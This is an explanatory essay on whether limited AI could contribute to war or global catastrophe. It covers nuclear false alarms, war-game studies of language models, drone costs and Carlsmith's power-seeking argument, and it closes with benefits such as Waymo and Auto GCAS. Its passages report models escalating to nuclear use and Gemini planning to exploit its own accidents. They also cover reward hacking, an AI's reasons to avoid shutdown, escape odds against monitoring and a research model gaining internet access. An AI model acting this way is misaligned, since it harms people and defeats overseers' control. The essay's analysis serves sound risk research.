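Petrov probably played a smaller part in preventing nuclear war than his reputation as "the man who saved the world" suggests. He could not launch missiles himself, and the alerts went to the General Staff automatically. According to Chatham House, a confirmed warning could have led to a preliminary command that made the forces ready to receive a launch order. Soviet leaders would probably still have waited for more evidence, possibly for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

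An automated system's response would have depended on its rule for launching. A system that launched on a satellite warning alone would have started a nuclear war because of a reflection, while one that also required a radar detection would not have fired. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would make a poor rule, because an earlier American false alarm reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. The Arms Control Association writes that President Carter's national security adviser was a minute away from recommending retaliation when he learned that software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning system.

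Nuclear warning is an extreme case of the base-rate problem that affected the Patriot batteries. If a real attack comes on one night in a million and a satellite gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. If a radar has the same false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the satellite's, both will give a false alarm on one night in a million. That is as often as a real attack comes, so an alarm from both has only a 50% chance of being real.

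The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite that watched the same missile fields from another angle, so that at least one view would be free of reflections. This was probably a better safeguard than relying on another officer like Petrov. But a second sensor can't replace what he knew about American strategy and about a system that had entered service before it was ready.

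### Language models as national leaders

Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence that decision by summarizing intelligence or suggesting options, so researchers have tested what language models recommend in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight invented nations for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one, so 30 peaceful steps offset one nuclear attack.

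All five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and none moved significantly towards peace over the 14 days. They also built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

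A short instruction can greatly change such results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. However, the model still escalated somewhat by the end of the game, and their results also imply that a careless or aggressive instruction could make a model escalate more.

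In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Nuclear moves made the opponent back down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which ranged from a minor gesture to surrender.

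GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it won 75% of the games that had one and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Testing it only without deadlines would therefore have made it look safe.

Payne also built in accidents that could make an action more extreme than the model intended, and the opponent wasn't told when this happened. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Two of them turned drastic moves by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one accident, for example, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was reckless.

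The rules of the game probably account for much of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory, while the millions of deaths in a nuclear war carried no direct penalty. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that the opportunity might not come again. The game had no human players for comparison, so it can't show that real leaders would have behaved differently under the same rules.

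Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less escalation in a multiple-choice test. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions about nuclear policy in which real countries were the decision-makers. In the crisis questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although some recommended threatening to use them in more than 20%.

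| Study | Test | Models | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 150 simulations with eight nations | 5 | At most about 0.2% of actions by safety-trained models |
| Payne | 21 games between two nations | 3 | In 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Separate multiple-choice questions | 8 | Under 2% of answers to crisis questions |

The last two results are closer than they look, because a game includes many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, a strike would occur in

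1 − 0.98^31 = 47%

of games. The remaining gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from the way each side's moves provoked the other.

The most worrying finding by Jensen and colleagues for a government that wants advice may be that the models answered inconsistently. They asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the same question might get the opposite answer next time.

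None of these studies shows what a government would do. Real leaders have staff, rivals, voters and families, and they can call the other side or wait. The models tested are also older than the best ones of December 2026. The studies are good evidence that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, the wording of a question or chance. This is a reason to test any system that advises officials in the form they will use.

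### Attack and defense

If attacking is much easier than defending, each side has a reason to strike first. Cheap autonomy affects the balance between attack and defense differently depending on the weapon.

Limited military AI has helped defenders against long-range strike drones. Russia's Shahed drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs around $4 million, so an attacker could bankrupt a defender who relied on Patriots. Ukraine now also uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. Radar finds the Shahed, a pilot flies the interceptor towards it, and on some models software steers the interceptor for the last stretch. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time, destroying a $35,000 Shahed costs $6,000 on average.

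CSIS reports that Ukraine often stops more than 85% of these drones, though that figure combines interceptor drones with guns, missiles and other defenses. Even at 85%, 75 drones from an attack of 500 would get through.

Interceptor drones can catch a Shahed because it is slow and propeller-driven, but they can't catch a ballistic missile, which arrives at several times the speed of sound. Ukraine stopped only 10.2% of ballistic missiles in 2026, according to CSIS, which recommends giving Ukraine intelligence to strike missile launchers and factories deep inside Russia. A weak defense can spread a war in this way, because a country that can't stop missiles in flight has a strong reason to destroy them on the ground.

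Cheap drones can also threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to hit bombers at several air bases, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a state that fears losing its bombers to a surprise attack may put them on higher alert, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

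### Small states and armed groups

Autonomy helps weaker forces because software costs almost nothing to copy and runs on cheap, ordinary electronics, so an armed group can have a guided weapon without an air force. Such groups have long used land mines, which an expert quoted in Al-Monitor's *A moral red line* (2026) counts as autonomous weapons. Unlike a land mine, a drone can search for its victim.

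Cheap autonomy probably does more to help small forces cause damage than to help them win, because large states keep important advantages. They can build drones by the million, find distant targets with satellites and update their software when the enemy changes its jamming. The rocket group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software still had a launch that appears to have failed.

An attack by an armed group can be enough to start a war between states. If the group hits a refinery with a drone made from commercial parts, the victim may blame a neighboring government that supplied the group, or one that had nothing to do with it.

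### Could better information prevent wars?

The opposing view is that many wars begin because one side misjudges the other's strength or plans, and that AI can correct such mistakes. Software can search satellite images for troop movements every day, which makes a surprise attack harder to prepare and a false rumor easier to disprove. Precise weapons can also kill fewer bystanders, which may reduce pressure for revenge.

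The Soviet backup satellite supports this argument, but Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows its limits. Satellite images revealed the Russian build-up for months beforehand, and the war began anyway. Russia's leaders seem to have misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight, which satellite images could not show. Precise information can also increase the danger, because a state that knows exactly where its rival's missiles are may be tempted to destroy them first.

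Counting wars will not soon show whether limited military AI makes them more likely to start or spread. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, but by the rule of three, that record is still compatible with a yearly risk of nuclear use as high as about 3.7%.

Smaller incidents are common enough to study. Researchers could compare how often clashes involving crewed and uncrewed aircraft led to a deadly response. If drone incidents were much more common but only slightly less likely to escalate, that would support the pessimistic view that limited military AI makes wars more likely to start or spread. They could also put experienced officials through the same simulated crisis, give AI advice to a randomly chosen half, and record who misread the other side and who escalated. Jensen and colleagues call for expert answers to their own questions as a first step.

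The most useful evidence would be governments' records of near misses, including those in which software caught a human error. These records can take a long time to become public. People learned about Petrov's false alarm only in the 1990s.

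## Could AI below human level cause a global catastrophe?

Limited AI could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe that kills millions of people, most likely by helping someone make a biological weapon or by making a large war worse. Human extinction is much harder to bring about, and nobody has shown from start to finish how limited AI could cause it. The biggest uncertainty is about AI agents that plan and act by themselves. An agent might be good enough at a few important tasks to escape human control while still failing at many others.

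### Harm, catastrophe and extinction

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, are therefore also catastrophic, but most catastrophes would not be existential. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, thousands of times fewer than the several million deaths in Chin's example.

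Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three existential outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilization that the survivors can never reverse, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future. Each needs its own evidence. A war could kill billions without causing extinction, and a society that had not rebuilt after 50 years might still do so after 100.

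The gap between catastrophe and extinction is very wide. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, gives an example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave

8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000

alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team also concluded that exploding all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. Good evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe may therefore be very weak evidence that it could cause extinction.

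### Why a few abilities might be enough

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model with strong biological or hacking skills could do enormous damage even if it were poor at everything else, just as a toddler with a gun can be deadly. It also argues that, because AI progress has been uneven, the first dangers to whole societies will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

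Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reach a similar conclusion by examining four causes: malicious use, competition that pushes companies and armies to cut corners, accidents inside organizations, and rogue AI. They describe rogue AI as a problem of controlling agents far more intelligent than people. The other three causes involve human malice, haste or carelessness, so the AI only has to be good at the task in question.

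Their main example of malicious use is biology. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They argue that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over, and that the danger would grow in proportion. If each of the 30,000 had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of starting a deadly pandemic, the yearly risk would be 0.003%. It would rise to 0.3% if AI raised the number of people to 3 million.

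This calculation assumes AI makes the newcomers as capable as the experts they join. In the eight-week laboratory trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage, though today's models may help more.

Some people would certainly misuse such skills if they had them. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult's ambitions were far beyond its abilities, but AI could bring a similar group closer to achieving them.

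The argument shows that a dangerous system doesn't have to be general. But the comparison to a toddler with a loaded gun makes catastrophe look too easy, because the toddler only has to pull the trigger, whereas much work remains after a pathogen has been designed.

### Catastrophes by level of AI

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives the most thorough list of routes to catastrophe. It sorts several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause the disaster. It uses three levels of power: narrow AI, which includes game-playing programs, self-driving cars and the software of future military drones; "young" AI, which is more capable than most people but not yet vastly superior to them; and "mature" AI, which has already taken over the world.

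Disasters involving narrow AI come mainly from people who make mistakes, intend harm or take risks with other people's safety, whereas many of those involving young and mature AI come from the system's own goals.

| Route open to narrow AI | How it could become global |
|---|---|
| Malicious software | A virus that adapts to different hardware attacks cars, factories and power stations |
| Military robots | Cheap drones attack in huge numbers, or a robot army receives a mistaken order |
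| Biology | Someone designs several pathogens and releases them together |
| Nuclear weapons | Warning or planning software fails |
| Economy and culture | Automation leaves people without a role, or addictive entertainment leads them to have fewer children |
| Surveillance | A government builds a worldwide dictatorship |
| Military advantage | AI gives one state a decisive lead over all the others |

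Turchin and Denkenberger doubted that a narrow AI virus would cause extinction if it struck only one of these areas. They were more worried about many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies would have time to prepare. The classification also lists too little AI as a danger, because a world without very advanced systems might be unable to control other threats, such as engineered diseases.

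The list shows what to investigate but gives no estimate of how likely each route is. Its levels also fit current AI badly, because a model with uneven abilities belongs partly with young AI and partly below it. Asking which particular abilities a route needs is a better way to judge it.

### Could small armed drones kill everyone?

In 2017 campaigners released a fictional film about "slaughterbots", palm-sized drones that recognize a person, fly to the person's head and explode. The next year, Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, calculated what it would take for such drones to kill everyone. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, allowed one drone per person, and used the $30 price of a small camera drone:

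10 billion × $30 = $300 billion.

He thought this cost was too high even for a superpower, and it didn't include delivery. Small drones at the time could fly for about ten minutes and cover 1 or 2 kilometers. He assumed a superpower would pay at most $100 billion, so each drone could cost no more than $10.

Turchin expected the price of a drone to fall from just under $10 in bulk to about $1.30. He used a model of manufacturing costs in which making 1,000 times as many drones cuts the price of each one to a seventh. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so each doubling lowers the price by about 18% (1 − 7^(−1/10)).

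The war in Ukraine suggests that this was too optimistic about cost. Ukraine was already building drones by the million, yet a terminal guidance add-on alone costs $50 to $100 there, five to ten times his budget for a whole drone. The comparison isn't exact, because the add-on is for a larger drone and chips may become much cheaper.

His first estimate also assumed that every drone kills someone. Suppose instead that each has a 75% chance, in line with CSIS's estimate for guided drones in Ukraine. If *n* drones attack each of 8 billion people, and the attempts are independent, the number of survivors is

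8 billion × 0.25^*n*.

At a 75% success rate, one drone per person would leave 2 billion people alive, and ten per person would leave about 7,600. It would take 17 per person, or 136 billion drones, to bring the expected number of survivors below one. An attacker who knew where the survivors were could use far fewer, but the last survivors would be the hardest to find. The 75% figure is also generous, because it comes from drones attacking targets that someone had already found, and most people spend much of their time indoors.

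Turchin took the usual objections to the slaughterbot scenario and turned them into conditions that would all have to hold:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Superintelligent AI arrives at least several years after engineers have fitted a capable self-driving system into a small drone. Otherwise, the more advanced AI would be the bigger danger.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometers, possibly aboard larger ones.
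- They outnumber their targets and can get past defenses.
- Somebody builds them in enormous numbers, and a war, a hacker or a mistaken order sets them on civilians everywhere.

He put the chance that drones alone would cause extinction at about 1%, by judgment rather than calculation. Five independent conditions with a 40% chance each would give the same figure (0.4^5 ≈ 1%), but 40% seems far too high for the last condition, so his estimate is probably too high. However, the conditions are linked and so more likely to occur together, since an all-out arms race would both make drones cheaper and fill the warehouses.

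Defense is harder to judge. Turchin argued that it costs more than attack and always lags behind, and that good shelters could protect only a few people for a short time. Ukraine's cheap interceptors are evidence against his cost claim, though they target large, slow drones rather than swarms of tiny ones. Delivery may be the bigger obstacle. A billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tons, and he thought only large cargo ships could carry them. Other countries would probably notice the preparations.

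A drone catastrophe short of extinction is much more plausible. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns that software could pick out people by apparent ethnicity or religious dress, which would make genocide easier. Killing a million people would not require $1 drones or worldwide range, and Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024. The AI would only have to recognize people and steer towards them.

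Turchin thought drones were much more likely to add to a wider disaster, such as a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examine how drone swarms and the use of AI around nuclear weapons could contribute to a global catastrophe.

### Could smaller harms add up?

Most writing about AI and extinction imagines a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. She compares it to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total is not. Her example is set in 2040 and runs as follows:

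1. Fake media, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have weakened trust, markets and governments.
2. A cyberattack that uses AI cuts off electricity on three continents.
3. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable.
4. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
5. Errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks.
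6. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
7. Civilization collapses for good.

The story doesn't require any single system to be superintelligent or have any goals, but it assumes AI well beyond today's. By 2040 in the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI systems maintain themselves.

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose AI adds *s* units of damage to society each year, and society repairs a fraction *r* of all the damage that has built up. The total stops growing when the yearly repairs equal the new damage, which happens at

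*s* / *r*.

If society suffers 5 new units of damage a year and repairs 20% of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 25 units. If the repair rate falls to 5%, the total climbs to 100. So steady harm alone doesn't lead to collapse, but harm that also damages society's ability to repair itself might. Kasirzadeh expects AI to damage that ability. Disinformation is the most convincing example, because people who can't agree on what has gone wrong will struggle to fix it.

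One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide within weeks, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies largely recovered. She also concedes that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations. Until they do, the chain connecting the individual harms is a hypothesis, though the harms themselves are well documented.

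Damage could also build up gradually, without a blackout or war. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing decisions to automated systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take back control. Delegation is common today, but people can usually reverse it. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people would lose that ability.

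### Could people lose control of a limited system?

Loss of control differs from the other routes because the AI would resist attempts to stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known version of the argument, whose central idea is that power is useful for almost any goal. An agent with a long project will fail if somebody switches it off, so avoiding shutdown would help it succeed even though nobody asked it to. If its goals were also flawed, people would want to correct it, and it would have a reason to prevent them.

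Carlsmith names three properties that make a system dangerous in this way:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining power over people, or from an attempt to turn it off, and it uses that knowledge in its plans.

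AlphaGo plans its moves, but it models only the Go board and so has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness. A model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner if it isn't using the plan to pursue an objective of its own.

Sources disagree about whether a system with all three properties has to match people at everything. Transformer lists loss of control among the risks that rely on general intelligence. Carlsmith disagrees, and deliberately set his standard below human-level AI. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini also disagree, and say in *Artificial Intelligence* that what matters is great skill at tasks that help to gain power, which they call "supercapability". They add that many cooperating copies might gain power without being individually brilliant, and that people might hand it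 over, for example by putting AI in charge of military drones.

Carlsmith's side has the better argument. An AI that was brilliant at hacking would not be easier to contain because it was bad at animation. But a weakness can matter if the AI's plan requires the skill it lacks. If an escape takes 20 steps and the AI has a 90% chance of completing each one, it has only a 12% chance of completing them all (0.9^20). At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. An AI that could fail unnoticed and try again would do better, so uneven abilities protect people mainly when they are monitoring the AI.

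The leading agents of 2026 partly fit this description. They carry out long plans and outperform nearly everyone in parts of mathematics, but it is less clear that they beat the best people at hacking or persuasion. In Payne's war games, Gemini planned to look reckless, which is some evidence of strategic awareness. However, the rules rewarded gaining territory, so this doesn't show that a model would seek power without such an incentive.

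There is better evidence that training can produce unintended behavior. Bales and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It was rewarded for points, so it steered in circles collecting them and didn't win. Another program learned to gather shields as protection against monsters, and kept gathering them where there were no monsters. These examples don't show that a more capable system would try to take control, which depends on the goals it actually has. Carlsmith's personal estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 was at first about 5%, and he raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

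Causing human extinction would be harder than causing a global catastrophe. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues concluded that an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding its actions, and keep running after society had collapsed. They found no scenario in which this could happen by accident. Limited AI is furthest from meeting the last requirement, because someone would have to run the power stations and replace broken machines, and robots are still bad at ordinary physical work.

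Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry and could kill people with simple technology. That may be true, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the hardest part. A permanent loss of human control would already be an existential catastrophe in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, even if nobody had died.

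### Have the agents of 2026 weakened the objections?

**Narrow systems can't plan beyond their task.** A drone's recognition software can't plot against its operator because it has no concept of an operator. Much useful work, including translation and protein classification, doesn't seem to need an agent with broad plans, so Carlsmith accepts that the economy might rely mostly on such tools. This objection still holds for narrow AI, but no longer for general-purpose AI, whose agents did nearly all the work in the ShinyHunters thefts.

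A related objection is that software can't act physically on its own. It can't open a dam unless someone has connected the dam to a network and given the software permission, and sensible operators do neither. Agents have weakened this objection too, because companies give them passwords and tools to make them more useful, and agents can steal others. The objection remains strong for anything that requires physical work.

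People can also switch a system off. They own the computers, and a company has a strong incentive to stop a product that is about to ruin it. Carlsmith agrees that systems are much easier to stop if they don't seek power. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident is evidence that developers can't always contain a model but can stop work when they notice a problem. An off switch is less useful if nobody notices the problem in time, if thousands of people have downloaded the model, or if the system is a drone without a radio link.

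The final objection is that estimates of extinction are guesses about events that may never happen, yet they compete for money and political attention with harms that AI already contributes to. These harms include wrongful deaths, theft and surveillance, and investigators can identify the victims. Researchers are divided over this objection. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

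Better agents don't settle that dispute. Kasirzadeh thinks the division is a mistake, because today's harms could be the early stages of a collapse. At least for limited AI, much of the work to prevent catastrophes is worth doing whichever side is right, because fixing software flaws and screening DNA orders also protect people from ordinary crimes. The objection is stronger against research that would be useful only if a superintelligence appeared.

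### Which abilities does each route need?

| Route | What the AI must do | What the evidence shows | What is only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Supply the expert knowledge or skill that an attacker lacks | AI helps novices with biology tasks on a computer | AI would enable them to make and spread a pandemic disease |
| Mass drone attack | Recognize people and steer towards them | Drones have reportedly killed people with nobody in the loop | Someone could deliver enough drones to kill millions, or everyone |
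| Gradual damage | Do many ordinary tasks on a large scale | AI contributes to crime, surveillance and disinformation | The harms combine and society can't recover |
| Loss of control | Plan, understand power and excel at tasks that bring it | Agents can plan and carry out long tasks | An agent seeks power for itself and people fail to stop it |

Loss of control is the only route to catastrophe that requires the AI itself to have broad strategic abilities. On the other routes, people can do the planning, and existing AI has some of the necessary skills. AI might need even fewer abilities to help cause a nuclear war, because the weapons already exist and a false warning could contribute to their use.

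## What good can limited AI do, and could development stop there?

Limited AI already saves lives, and the best-measured benefits come from narrow systems that drive cars or keep fighter jets from crashing into the ground. Several writers have proposed keeping such systems while never building human-level AI. Stopping there is technically possible, but governments would probably have to enforce it, because companies and armies gain from systems that can do more with less supervision.

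### Driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
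| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, while average human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

The cars avoid the most injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15 with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an expected 93. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes (88 compared with 169), probably because the software can do little about the driver behind the car.

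The human figures come from police records for ordinary streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. That correction helps Waymo but doesn't account for the result. Without it, the human rate would be

3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles,

and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

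Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By that standard, driverless Waymos had 64 reportable crashes up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The Waymo was possibly or definitely the main cause of only 10 of them.

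IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% drop, but it covers only crashes with injuries and includes later driving. The IIHS figure probably understates the improvement in San Francisco, because it compares Waymo with drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, where crashes are more common.

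Both studies compare Waymo with average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so they don't show that the software is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Nearly half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study (31 of 64) were empty, which makes the injury figures look better but can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians.

Critics also think it is too early to draw conclusions about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs about a billion miles before anyone can know. He added that most of its driving has been in places with good conditions. When the article appeared, American companies had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis on the road, compared with 285 million registered vehicles in the country. There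 had been 36,640 road deaths the year before.

The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. Starting November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, although they hit nothing and hurt nobody (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars, because they could enter closed freeway lanes and didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

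Even a narrow system can have uneven abilities. Driving software that rarely hits a pedestrian can fail to interpret a police officer's raised hand.

### Software that takes the controls

Most F-16 pilots who die in crashes fly an undamaged jet into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have passed out. Engineers first tried warnings, but Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 received six different warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to an alarm, and pilots ignored or switched off alarms that sounded too early.

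The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014, flies the jet out of danger instead:

1. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the software locates the jet on the map and finds the highest ground ahead.
3. It constantly predicts the path the jet would take if it began to escape at that moment.
4. When the predicted path touches the ground, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 *g*, or five times the force of gravity.

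The hard part was deciding when the system should act. In tests, pilots diving at the ground did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained to react, which is enough time for a computer but not for a person. A pilot flying low on purpose will rarely notice the system and can override it.

Air Combat Command reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an older count. The numbers are small, but the evidence for each rescue is unusually direct. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about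 six months apart and would almost certainly have died without the software.

Auto GCAS and MCAS, the program involved in the 737 MAX crashes, both move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. But one faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down during a normal climb, whereas Auto GCAS is designed to stay inactive until the jet is about to crash.

If the pilot of a small aircraft can't fly, Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, announces its plans by radio, lands the plane and stops it on the runway. It was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, near Denver, according to *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025). The aircraft was a Beechcraft King Air built in 1984, and a workshop had added Autoland ten months earlier (King Air Magazine).

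After the cabin lost pressure, the two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on, according to Heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. No passengers were on board (ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025), and the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma the next day. The landing is good evidence that Autoland works outside tests, but it doesn't show how the system would perform with nobody able to help, because the two pilots were conscious and could have stepped in.

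Both systems follow rules that engineers wrote, so some people would call them automation rather than AI. They still count as limited AI here because they make a life-or-death decision that a person used to make. They can do so safely because their goal is simple and almost every pilot shares it, which is to avoid hitting the ground.

### Proteins, drugs and diagnosis

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

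AlphaFold first collects related proteins from other species, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold*. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network trained on known structures uses these clues to predict the protein's 3D shape and estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is.

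In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein structures, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind and its partners have since released more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Nobody can say how many lives these predictions have saved, because predicting a protein's shape is only an early step towards a medicine.

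Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is much further along. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick a protein to target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the drug on 71 patients for 12 weeks in *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 milliliters among the 17 on a placebo. The groups were so small that chance could explain much of the difference.

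Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* that the first patient in a larger Phase 3 trial of rentosertib took the drug on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Many drugs fail at this stage, so rentosertib is promising but does not yet benefit patients in general.

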